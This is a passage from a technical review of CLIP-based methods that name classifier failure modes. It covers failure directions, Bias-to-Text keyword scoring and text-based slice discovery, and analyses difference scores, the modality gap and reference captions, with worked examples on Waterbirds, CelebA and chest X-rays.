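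The restriction also affects the captions. If a class has two equally common kinds of error that lie in perpendicular directions, the failure direction will point roughly halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. A vague caption that fits both a little can then score higher than an accurate caption for either. Jain and colleagues leave separating several failure modes to future work.

### Checking captions without labels

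The researchers also looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they used a classifier trained on only a fifth of the data, because one trained on all of it made too few errors. The captions and example images suggested that white cats on grass and black dogs were hard to classify, and that brown cats were easy.

The team's blog post, also titled *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, gives captions for ImageNet's tench class, a kind of fish. The hard caption is "a photo of a close-up fish", and the easy caption is "a photo of an orange fish with a person". The easy caption is more informative because it suggests that the classifier relies on the person holding the fish. Comparing the captions at the two ends of a direction can therefore reveal an error caused by something missing from the image.

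ImageNet has no labels for close-up fish, so Jain and colleagues tested the captions with CLIP. For each class, they ranked the test images by CLIP similarity to the hard caption and measured the classifier's accuracy on the most similar ones, then did the same for the easy caption. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, average accuracy across classes was clearly lower on the images most similar to the hard captions than on those most similar to the easy ones.

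The captions were chosen without the test images, so this does test prediction. A developer could use a hard caption as a search query and expect to find images with more errors. But the result does not show that the images fit the caption, because CLIP was used to select both the caption and the images. Suppose CLIP places "zoo" close to pictures of forests. "Zoo" might then be selected as the caption for waterbirds misclassified in a forest. A search for "zoo" would return more waterbirds in forests, and the classifier would do badly on them. The caption would therefore pass the test even if none of the pictures showed a zoo.

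Johnson and colleagues measured how often such searches return the wrong images. For five descriptions of COCO photographs, such as giraffes with zebras, they retrieved the 80 closest images of the class and checked each by eye. They compared plain CLIP similarity with a contrastive ranking, which favours images that fit the description better than they fit the class name alone.

| Ranking | Images that fit the description | Accuracy on all retrieved images | Accuracy on those that fit |
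|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 48% | 65% | 47% |
| Contrastive | 75% | 35% | 30% |

Fewer than half the images fitted their captions when ranked by plain similarity, which Jain and colleagues also used. The choice of ranking changed the measured accuracy by 30 percentage points, and by 17 even among images that did fit. Plain similarity can also favour easy pictures. The classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Comparing a hard caption with an easy one cancels only the part of this bias that affects both captions equally.

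Jain and colleagues also used the hard captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and retrained the classifier's last layer with 100 generated images per class. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on real images near the hard captions more than using images generated from the reference captions did, although overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. The result shows that the captions can be useful for repair, but it does not independently check their meaning, because Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP again selected the test images.

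The captions may not explain the errors of a particular classifier. Those found for one ImageNet classifier also picked out hard images for two other types of network, almost as well as captions found for those networks themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that the directions generalise. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that many captions describe images that are hard for any classifier rather than something this one learned.

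### The chest X-ray case

In the paper's medical example, the method found a pattern but did not name it. Jain and colleagues trained a classifier on ChestX-ray14, a public chest X-ray dataset, and examined its errors on effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without effusion, the images with the lowest decision values were blurrier and darker than the rest. The researchers suspected that the patient's position was the cause. In most of the X-rays, the beam passes from back to front (posterior-anterior), which gives a clearer picture but requires a patient well enough to stand. The others are anterior-posterior (AP) views, taken from front to back.

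The dataset records each image's view, so they could check. AP views made up 38.2% of the images without effusion, 55.4% of the classifier's errors on them and 59.8% of the images the SVM flagged. These shares imply an error rate of about 18% on AP views and 9% on the others. The SVM flagged 28.1% of the images although the classifier got only 12.6% wrong, so the classifier was right about more than half of the flagged images.

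People made this discovery without captions. They noticed the blur, knew what might cause it and had labels to test the idea. A developer without those labels would have had only the blurry images. In one experiment, *LADDER* (2024), a later method, has models trained on radiology images write a report on each chest X-ray and uses those reports as its text. The reports can help identify the view only if the models mention it.

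Most of the flagged images are AP views, and the view separates errors from successes, but it is less certain that the view causes the errors. Among patients who did have effusion, AP views were the easy ones, as expected if the classifier treated an AP view as a sign of illness. It might instead respond to the blur, to the words "AP" or "portable" printed on some of the images, or to other signs of disease in patients too ill to stand. Among patients with a mass in the lung, however, AP views were hard.

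## Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions, checked by a difference in similarity

Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim and colleagues, takes its candidate keywords from the errors, whereas Domino and failure directions choose from phrases that someone listed without looking at the errors. Bias-to-Text uses a captioning model to describe each misclassified image in a sentence, and a second program to pick out the words that recur. It then uses CLIP to check whether those words match the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

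### From images to keywords

The method handles one class at a time and needs a validation set with class labels. Its default captioner is ClipCap, which turns CLIP's vector for an image into a sentence. YAKE, a keyword extractor, then extracts up to 20 keywords, each one to three words long, from all the captions for the class's misclassified images. On a single graphics card, captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about 30 minutes, and extracting and scoring the keywords took under a minute.

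For waterbirds that the classifier mistook for landbirds, the captions include "a bird in the forest" and "biological species in a bamboo forest". The phrase "biological species" probably comes from ClipCap's training captions, in which general terms had replaced specific names. ClipCap uses it for all kinds of birds on all backgrounds, so "species" is one of the most frequent words in the captions of the errors even though it is unrelated to the errors. Counting the words in those captions can't show this, because the count leaves out the images that the classifier got right.

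The captioner also limits what the method can find, since a word that never appears in a caption can't become a candidate. *Bias-to-Text* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, compared five captioning models. All five produced "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds, but only ClipCap produced "surfer", and one model missed "man" on CelebA, where the known bias concerns gender. The choice of keyword extractor mattered less, since most of the keywords stayed the same when a simple word count replaced YAKE.

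### The difference score

For each keyword a, the method compares two averages of CLIP similarity, one over the misclassified images of the class and one over the correctly classified ones:

s(a) = mean of cos(x, a) over misclassified x − mean of cos(x, a) over correctly classified x

Kim and colleagues call this difference the CLIP score. Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, but the published scores go as high as 7.01, so they appear to be multiplied by 100. A score of 2.85 would then mean a difference of 0.0285.

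For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85, "forest" 2.27 and "woods" 2.24, while "species" scored −0.09 and "bird" −0.17. The last two scores are near zero because those words fit the misclassified and correctly classified images about equally well.

The average of many dot products with one text vector equals a single dot product with the average image vector. If t is the text vector of the keyword, the score can therefore also be written with prototypes:

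s = t · (z̄_wrong − z̄_correct)

This is Domino's rule for choosing a phrase, except that all the errors in the class form one group and the subtracted prototype comes from the correctly classified images instead of the whole class.

The score depends both on how strongly a word matches the images it fits and on how much more common those images are among the errors than among the successes. Suppose a forest in the picture raises its similarity to "forest" by 0.045, or 4.5 on the published scale, and nothing else affects that similarity. In the earlier Waterbirds example, 88% of the errors and 39% of the successes showed a forest, so "forest" scores 4.5 × (0.88 − 0.39), or about 2.2. Now suppose another feature affects its own word equally strongly and appears in 20% of the errors and none of the successes. Its word scores only 0.9, even though the classifier gets every picture with that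 feature wrong.

That would be too low for the cut-off that Kim and colleagues use when they label images with their keywords, which is 1.0. The earlier version treated words above 0.2 as highly biased. Several of the paper's own examples fall between these two values:

| Class or dataset | Keyword | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | player | 0.42 |
| Frosted images (ImageNet-C) | window | 0.81 |
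| Stove (Dollar Street) | fire | 0.80 |
| Plate rack (Dollar Street) | bucket | 0.78 |

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with artificial damage such as frost, and Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects in homes at different income levels. The researchers present all four keywords as discoveries, so in practice they treat 1.0 as a rule for one application and don't require every name to meet it.

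The scores also depend on how the keyword is phrased. Kim and colleagues scored the same keywords in four phrasings, from the bare word to "a photo of a bird in [word]". The score for "forest" ranged from 1.81 to 2.28, always above 1.0. The score for "wild" ranged from −0.06 to 0.45, always below 1.0 but on both sides of the older cut-off of 0.2. Replacing CLIP with another image-text model changes the scores too.

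### What a correlation of −0.95 shows

To show that the score measures bias, Kim and colleagues compared it with what they call subgroup accuracy. In this test, subgroup accuracy is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correctly classified image has a higher similarity to the keyword than a randomly drawn misclassified one. Despite its name, it is not the share of correct answers on images that match the keyword. The AUROC was 0.29 for "bamboo" and 0.50 for "bird", where 0.50 means no separation.

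The correlation between the score and this AUROC was −0.95 across the waterbird keywords, −0.98 for landbirds and −0.97 for CelebA's blond class. Kim and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how severe a bias is.

But both quantities are computed from the same two sets of similarities. The score is the difference between the sets' averages, and the AUROC measures how often a similarity from one set exceeds one from the other. When the averages move apart, the AUROC has to move away from 0.5 unless the shapes of the distributions change a great deal.

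The relation is exact if the similarities in each set follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ. Let C be the similarity of a random correctly classified image and W that of a random misclassified one. Their means differ by s, so C − W is normal with mean −s and variance 2σ². The AUROC is the probability that C − W is positive:

AUROC = P(C > W) = Φ(−s / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula uses only the keyword's score and its spread. With σ = 2.5, chosen to fit "forest" and "woods", it gives the last column below.

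| Keyword | Score | Published AUROC | AUROC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| bamboo | 2.85 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| forest | 2.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| woods | 2.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| species | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| bird | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Over this range of scores, the curve is almost straight, and the correlation between the second and last columns is −1.00 to two decimals. For the published AUROCs of these five words, it is −0.96. We should therefore expect a strong negative correlation before looking at any images. Random vectors in place of the text vectors would also produce one, as long as their scores varied and their spreads were similar. The test can't show that a keyword describes the images or that the classifier responds to what the keyword names.

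The largest departure from the formula is "bamboo", which has the highest score of the five but separates errors from successes less well than "forest" and "woods". This is probably because only some of the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo forests. Misclassified pictures with those backgrounds would be very similar to "bamboo" and raise the average for the errors, while waterbirds misclassified in a broadleaf forest would raise it little. The difference score doesn't divide by the spread, so a word that fits some of the errors very well can score higher than one that fits most of them fairly well.

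The earlier version defined subgroup accuracy as the classifier's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword, which would have been a more independent check. Kim and colleagues still list these accuracies in their appendix, with 20 keywords per class. The correlations between these accuracies and the score, calculated from those lists, are much weaker.

| Class | Correlation of score with AUROC | Correlation of score with accuracy on images captioned with the word |
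|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | −0.95 | −0.06 |
| Landbird | −0.98 | −0.57 |
| Blond hair | −0.97 | −0.48 |

Some of these accuracies must be very noisy because so few captions contain the keyword. Two waterbird keywords, "area" and "great bird", have an accuracy of 0%, and without them the waterbird correlation is −0.40. The correlation is negative, as Kim and colleagues expected, but the score predicts accuracy much less well than a correlation of −0.95 suggests.

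The accuracies in these lists are also low because of how the keywords are chosen, which is unrelated to bias. Every keyword comes from the captions of misclassified images, so each one matches at least one image the classifier got wrong. The classifier is right on 75.6% of waterbirds overall, and 18 of the 20 keywords have a lower accuracy, including "species" at 74.2%.

The score also doesn't measure how many errors a bias causes. Kim and colleagues computed scores for a second Waterbirds classifier, trained by a method that usually raises worst-group accuracy to about 90%. Compared with the first classifier, the score for "ocean" among landbirds fell from 3.41 to 1.98, but among waterbirds the score for "forest" fell only from 2.12 to 1.83, and the score for "tree" rose from 1.45 to 1.66. The score compares the average misclassified image with the average correctly classified one, so the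 score for "forest" stays high if a classifier makes far fewer errors but most of the misclassified images still show a forest.

### Retraining with the keywords

That second classifier was trained with Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the classifier can't reach a low loss by getting a rare group wrong. The method requires a group label for each training image, which the keywords can supply.

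Kim and colleagues used CLIP to sort the Waterbirds training images by background. For land they used "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", and for water "ocean", "beach", "surfer", "boat", "dock", "water" and "lake". CLIP compared each image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and assigned it to the background with the closest phrase. For CelebA, they used CLIP to sort faces into male and non-male, with "man" and "male" for the first group and an empty string for the second. "Male" was not among the extracted keywords, so the grouping relied on some human knowledge of the bias.

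The keywords worked much better than the plain names "land" and "water" for labelling Waterbirds backgrounds. In the earlier version, Kim and colleagues measured a precision of 0.66 for the groups inferred with the keywords, so about a third of the assignments were wrong. Recall, the share of true members found, was 0.88. With the plain names, precision was 0.25 and recall was 0.59. On CelebA, precision and recall were both about 0.95 with either the keywords or the plain names.

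The researchers also compared this labelling with Domino and failure directions, and it identified the minority groups far more accurately than either. But the setup gave Bias-to-Text an advantage, because it uses CLIP to compare images with phrases that name the background or the person's gender, which is what the true labels record, whereas the other two methods look for images that resemble the errors. Domino also had to divide each class into two groups instead of its usual 25.

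Retraining with the inferred groups gave these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Training method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| JTT (no names) | 81.5 | 88.1 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| CNC (no names) | 88.8 | 89.9 | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Group DRO, groups from keywords | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
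| Group DRO, true groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |

This works very well as a repair, and nobody had to label the groups by hand. Worst-group accuracy rose by 28 percentage points on Waterbirds and 43 on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 5.2 and 1.7 points, respectively.

Such gains are weak evidence that the keywords are accurate, for two reasons that can be seen in the same table. First, CNC comes within about 2 points of the keyword groups on both datasets without using any words. Like JTT, it uses the errors or predictions of a first classifier to work out which images need more attention. Second, keyword groups with about a third of the assignments wrong did as well as the true groups on Waterbirds, so retraining may succeed even when the words behind the labels are inaccurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise in the labels may even have helped.

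Kim and colleagues tested the effect of a meaningless keyword on CelebA, where every picture shows a face, by adding a group defined by "face" to the one defined by "man". Worst-group accuracy was 90.00% with the extra group and 90.37% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. They explain that the images matched by a meaningless keyword are close to a random subset, and that giving a random subset extra weight does no harm. They use this to reassure readers that the method can run without someone checking each keyword. It also means that a developer who retrains on ten keywords and sees a large gain can't tell whether all ten were right or only one.

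Because the test kept "man" throughout, it shows that using a wrong name alongside a right one does no harm, but it doesn't show how well "face" would have done alone.

Other methods can improve worst-group accuracy without naming the groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that balancing the classes in training can do this without any information about groups. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds are the smaller class and include the smallest group, waterbirds in a forest, so giving the class more weight also gives that group more weight. Retraining only a classifier's final layer on held-out images also helps the worst group, even when those images are imbalanced. Hill (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining*, found that this was mainly because the groups were better balanced in the held-out set than in the training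 set. The method in *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (Zhu, 2025) trains a deliberately biased classifier and infers the groups from it.

### Adding keywords to CLIP's prompts

The other main application leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged. Kim and colleagues used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and added keywords to the text for each class, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". They wrote a version of each class's text for every keyword with a positive score, then averaged the text vectors of these versions to represent the class. Since both classes receive the same backgrounds, a forest in the picture should favour "landbird" less.

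| Texts for each class | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 50.3 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 85.2 |
| With the dataset's group names | 53.7 | 78.0 | 76.7 | 87.0 |
| With high-scoring keywords | 61.7 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| With low-scoring keywords | 45.4 | 70.8 | 72.9 | 88.0 |

This is better evidence for the score than the retraining results, because it includes a comparison with low-scoring keywords. If any additional text helped, those keywords would also have raised worst-group accuracy, but they lowered it on both datasets. The high-scoring keywords also worked better than the official group names, perhaps because "forest" describes the pictures better than "land" does.

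However, the keywords came from the errors of a network trained on Waterbirds, while the test measured a different classifier, CLIP itself. The gain suggests that the keywords describe backgrounds that matter on this dataset, but it doesn't show that they explain why the first classifier failed. And because the researchers added all the positive keywords together, the result doesn't show that "forest" or any other single keyword helped.

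The keywords also improve accuracy less when the starting prompts are stronger. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects, keywords such as "hand drawn" raised the accuracy of a small CLIP model from 37.1% to 41.1%. With a standard set of 80 hand-written prompt templates, the model reached 41.3% without keywords and 42.2% with them.

*Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi et al., 2025) repeated the main experiments and only partly confirmed the benefit for prompts. It did confirm that the method extracts bias keywords from captions, can identify whether a word represents a bias, and outperforms other discovery methods. Repeating the correlation between score and AUROC would add little support, since the formula predicts it for any set of images. The paper also rejected the claim that the keywords help find mislabelled images, because it found no relevant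 labelling errors that way.

### Where the captions fail

Bias-to-Text depends on a captioner that recognises what is in the pictures. When Kim and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, ClipCap described patients with a broken nose or a broken neck. For satellite images it wrote captions such as "a city from the air".

"Broken nose" doesn't describe a chest X-ray at all, whereas "a city from the air" may describe a satellite image correctly but fits too many others to separate the errors. The difference score might filter out both phrases, but it can't supply better ones. The researchers conclude that a specialised field needs its own captioning model.

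Captions of ordinary photographs also leave things out. In one example from the earlier version, ClipCap's caption failed to mention both the dog and the cat in a picture. The researchers suggest captioning separate parts of each image and combining the results. Some keywords also name things that are not in the pictures, such as "cave" for wardrobes in dark rooms.

Bias-to-Text requires labelled validation images, because a developer must know the right answers to collect the classifier's errors. *Classifier to Bias Toward Unsupervised Automatic Bias Detection for Visual Classifiers* (Guimard, 2025) describes a later method that doesn't need these labelled images and starts with only the classifier and a description of its task.

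Kim and colleagues warn that the captioner and CLIP may themselves be biased, and that users should not rely fully on the captions. They call human judges essential and say that the method should assist people rather than replace them.

The keyword "player" calls for this kind of judgement. The classifier recognised blond hair in only 27.8% of the blond celebrities whose captions contained the word, and the earlier version of the paper highlights a link between players and blond hair as a new discovery. But the example captions are about hockey and football players, and the pictures show men, so the keyword may reflect either a separate weakness or the known one with blond men. Telling which would require comparing blond athletes with other blond people of the same sex.

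## Why generic words score well, and what subtraction removes

Domino, failure directions and Bias-to-Text all subtract something before they rank their candidates. They need to, because a word's raw similarity to the misclassified images depends largely on things unrelated to the errors, such as what the whole class looks like. The methods subtract different things, and some subtractions do not change the ranking.

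### A worked example

The example below compares three candidate words with images of five waterbirds, two of which the classifier got wrong. The similarities are invented but lie in CLIP's usual range.

| Word | Wrong 1 (forest) | Wrong 2 (forest) | Right 1 (water) | Right 2 (water) | Right 3 (forest) | Mean of wrong | Mean of right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.265 | 0.270 | −0.005 |
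| "forest" | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.035 |
| "lake" | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.185 | 0.220 | −0.035 |

Ranking words by their mean similarity to the misclassified images would put "bird" first. The word describes both of those images, but it is useless as a name for the errors because it describes the three correctly classified images equally well. Subtracting each word's mean similarity to the correctly classified images puts "forest" first.

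Some words also have higher baseline scores than others. *SuperCLIP* (2025) ranks words by their CLIP similarity to COCO photographs. "Zebras", "giraffes" and "kites" rank highest, and "looks", "are" and "itself" lowest. Nouns for distinctive objects therefore start with higher scores than words for states or relations, even when the errors share a state such as blur.

### One formula for the subtraction rules

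The difference score of a word is t · v, where t is the word's text vector and v is the difference between the two average image vectors, z̄_wrong − z̄_correct. Whatever all the images of the class share appears in both averages, so it cancels in v.

Domino subtracts the average of the whole class instead. If p is the share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, that average is

z̄_class = p · z̄_wrong + (1 − p) · z̄_correct

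When all the errors of the class form one group, Domino's rule therefore gives

t · (z̄_wrong − z̄_class) = (1 − p) · t · v

The factor 1 − p, the classifier's accuracy on the class, is the same for every word, so the two rules rank words identically but give them different scores. Bias-to-Text's classifier was right on 75.6% of waterbirds, so its score of 2.27 for "forest" would become 1.72 under Domino's rule. The same cut-off under Domino's rule would correspond to different Bias-to-Text scores for classes with different accuracies.

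In practice, Domino splits the errors into several groups. For a group that makes up a share q of the class, the rule then equals (1 − q) times the difference between the group and all the other images in the class, including the other errors. The classifier in the earlier example misclassified 60 of 266 waterbirds. Suppose that half of these errors and half of the successes are ducks. Domino might put the 30 misclassified ducks in one group, 27 of them in a forest. "Duck" describes all of this group and 44% of the rest of the class, while "forest" describes 90% and 45%. If CLIP responds equally strongly to both words, Domino names the group "duck", although ducks are no more common among the errors than among the successes. Over all 60 errors, the difference score for "duck" would be about zero.

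A reference caption works on the text side. With r as its vector, the score of a word against the misclassified images becomes

(t − r) · z̄_wrong = t · z̄_wrong − r · z̄_wrong

The last term is the same for every word, so this subtraction cannot change the ranking. This is also true when the image side is already a difference. In the table below, the reference caption has a mean similarity of 0.270 to the wrong images and 0.275 to the right ones; both values are invented.

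| What the rule subtracts | "bird" | "forest" | "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.265 | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| Mean of the correct images | −0.005 | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| Mean of the whole class | −0.003 | 0.021 | −0.021 |
| Reference caption | −0.005 | −0.025 | −0.085 |
| Reference caption and mean of the correct images | 0.000 | 0.040 | −0.030 |

In failure directions, the boundary's vector −w takes the place of v. It also points from the successes towards the errors, though the SVM fits it differently. The reference caption affects that method's ranking only through the division by ‖c − r‖, which makes the scores of captions close to the reference unreliable. A reference caption also makes a score of zero meaningful. In the last row, zero means that a word is no more tied to the errors than a plain description of the class is.

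### The modality gap

Matching images and texts lie some distance apart in CLIP's space. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) measured this modality gap on COCO in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* and found an average distance of 1.18 between a caption and its image. For embeddings of length 1, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.30, so even correct captions get low scores.

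The gap is also nearly the same for every object class. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the images and captions of each class, the gaps had an average length of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and their cosine with the overall gap averaged 0.94. For single image-caption pairs, this cosine was only 0.70, so a constant gap describes groups of images much better than individual ones. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) checked 23 combinations of model and dataset and found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text.

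Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the explanations. One is that the two encoders' outputs start in separate narrow cones because of random initialization, and training fails to bring them together. The training temperature, which is the reciprocal of the scale factor that multiplies CLIP's similarities, also affects the gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a gap of 0.88 for a CLIP model fine-tuned at a temperature of 0.01, and a gap of 0.007 at a temperature of 1.

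Suppose each image vector is x = u + g, where u holds the content and g is the constant offset due to the gap. The raw similarity of a word with vector t then includes t · g. This term differs from word to word but doesn't depend on the image. It cancels in the difference score because it appears in both averages.

Sharma and Saxena's experiments show how large this word-dependent part can be. They subtracted a fixed offset from the image vectors in zero-shot classification, which is equivalent to adding a different constant to each class's score. This changed 27% of the predictions, but accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7% because many of the changes corrected earlier mistakes. Rankings of words by raw similarity could change on this scale too.

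Closing the modality gap first does not stop CLIP from favouring certain texts. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved images and texts towards each other in steps. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the predictions concentrated on a few labels. The value of −g · t predicted which labels gained, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 across ten datasets. The correction had replaced one set of favoured texts with another. The difference score needs no such correction, as long as the image vectors are not rescaled to length 1 after the offset is removed. Rescaling multiplies each image vector by a different number, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

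### Using text in place of images

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap is roughly perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. A classifier that separates image vectors by content should therefore be unaffected by the gap and give similar results on text vectors. They tested this with a linear classifier trained to detect 80 kinds of object from CLIP's image vectors. Its macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the objects, was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on their captions. Subtracting the average image vector from every image vector, and the average text vector from every text vector, raised the caption score to 0.62.

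This lets researchers search for error slices without images. Zhang and colleagues combined bird species and places into sentences, ran them through a Waterbirds classifier and recorded where it did badly. They did the same for a dataset of coloured shapes whose training images showed only orange triangles and green squares.

| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
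| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The Waterbirds predictions are very close to the classifier's actual results. On the shapes, the method found both real weaknesses, but it also predicted failures on pink and red triangles, which the classifier almost always got right. The paper counts pink triangles among the correctly identified slices, but its own image results contradict this. A slice found through text is therefore a hypothesis that still has to be tested on images.

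The dataset's images cannot show whether forest or the lack of water causes the Waterbirds errors, but text can help, because a sentence can leave the background out. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each place name changed the predicted probability of "waterbird", averaged over sentences with and without it. "Ocean" raised the probability by 0.31 and "lake" by 0.07, while "broadleaf forest" lowered it by 0.15 and "bamboo forest" by 0.19. This suggests that the classifier responds to both water and forest, at least when the input is text.

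The sentences pass through the classifier itself, so the results are direct evidence about it, but the classifier must be built on CLIP's vectors. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, extended the idea to other classifiers by training a small network on unlabelled images to translate CLIP's image vectors into the classifier's own. For blond hair, the method found "man" and "beard". It also returned some incomprehensible words that people had to filter out, possibly because the translation was imperfect.

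### What the texts share

Text vectors have a common part too. Suppose every text vector is t = t′ + h, with the same h for all words. The difference score becomes

t · v = t′ · v + h · v

The second term is the same for every word, so the ranking does not change. But every score shifts by h · v, so zero no longer separates words associated with the errors from words associated with the successes. If the shift were 0.02 in the worked example, "forest" would score 0.055, "bird" 0.015 and "lake" −0.015. On the scale Kim and colleagues use, "bird" would score 1.5 and pass their cut-off of 1.0.

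The shift is zero if the errors and the successes are equally close to text in general, but they may not be. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image's similarity to the name of any one object in it falls as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the names score about as low as they do on random noise. If a classifier fails mainly on cluttered scenes, many object names will therefore be less similar to the errors than to the successes. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports that images more similar to the blank phrase "a photo of a" also get higher scores across the classes.

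Kim and colleagues' comparison of scoring models shows how far the scores can move. They kept the classifier and keywords fixed and replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on public data, and with two other image-text models, BLIP and BLIP-2. (The paper's CLIP scores for a word vary slightly between its tables, so some differ from those given earlier.)

| Class | Keyword | CLIP | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP | BLIP |
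|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | man | 1.06 | 4.04 | 2.23 | 1.19 |
| Blond hair | player | 0.35 | 2.67 | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| Blond hair | face | −0.28 | 1.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Blond hair | actress | −1.63 | −4.25 | −2.48 | −1.68 |
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | 9.85 | 4.68 | 5.22 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 7.08 | 4.43 | 3.47 |
| Waterbird | bird | −0.09 | −0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Waterbird | pond | −0.27 | −1.69 | −0.63 | −0.92 |

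All four models put the keywords in the same order within each class, which supports the ranking, at least for these eight words. But the scores themselves vary between models. Every picture in CelebA shows a face, so "face" should score about zero. It scores −0.28 with CLIP and 1.46 with BLIP-2, which is above the cut-off for a bias keyword. "Player" falls below the cut-off with CLIP but well above it with BLIP-2.

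A shared shift explains only part of this, because "face" rises while "actress" falls. A straight line fitted to the four blond-hair keywords suggests that BLIP-2's scores are about three times CLIP's, plus about 1.4. The line for the waterbird keywords also multiplies CLIP's scores by about three, but subtracts about 0.5. The shift h · v depends on the images being compared as well as on the model, so a developer who changes the scoring model cannot use one new cut-off for every class.

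The sign of a score can also change with the model and the captions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, studied a CLIP-based safety score for a simulated racing car. They compared frames from shortly before a collision with matched frames from the same run, which amounts to a difference score with collisions in place of errors. With a small CLIP model, similarity to the captions describing danger was 0.23 standard deviations lower before a collision, which was not distinguishable from zero. With a larger CLIP model and the same captions, it was 0.84 standard deviations higher. With the small model and two short labels instead of the eight captions, it was 0.39 higher.

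The safety score is the average similarity to the safe captions minus the average similarity to the danger captions. Because of this subtraction, the score fell consistently before collisions, in every set-up, but it did not measure danger. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that it mainly tracked whether the frame still looked like the scene in the captions. A score built only from what all the captions had in common, a car on a racetrack, kept 73% of the effect, and negating the safe captions changed little.

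### Finding a better zero

One obvious correction is to subtract the average text vector of all the candidates. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier metric for image generators that does this and then takes the cosine. They prove that if the list contains only two words, the words' scores are exact opposites, because the average lies halfway between the two vectors and subtracting it leaves one the negative of the other. With "forest" and "trees" as the only candidates, one word would seem to describe the errors and the other the successes. Longer lists weaken the effect, but Lu and colleagues still saw large changes after removing a single word.

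A fixed set of neutral words avoids this dependence on the list. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) uses 45 general terms, such as "object", "things" and "texture", to estimate what text vectors have in common. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* proposes "empty" prompts for a similar purpose. Both methods were designed for recognising objects, but a naming method could subtract the neutral texts' difference score from every candidate's score. This would not change the ranking, but it would bring the scores of words like "face" closer to zero.

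Lu and colleagues' own solution gives each word a separate reference by comparing "This is a photo of" a thing with "This is a photo without" it. The weak point is "without", because CLIP handles negation badly. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, the negated safe captions correlated at 0.95 with the originals. Lu and colleagues reply that their method needs only a meaningful direction from one prompt to the other, and report tests that support this.

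### Texts that are close to everything

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others, an effect called hubness. *SPECS* (2025) describes it in CLIP-type models as captions that are overly similar to many images. If the candidates include such a caption, ranking them by raw similarity may put it first for almost any group of errors.

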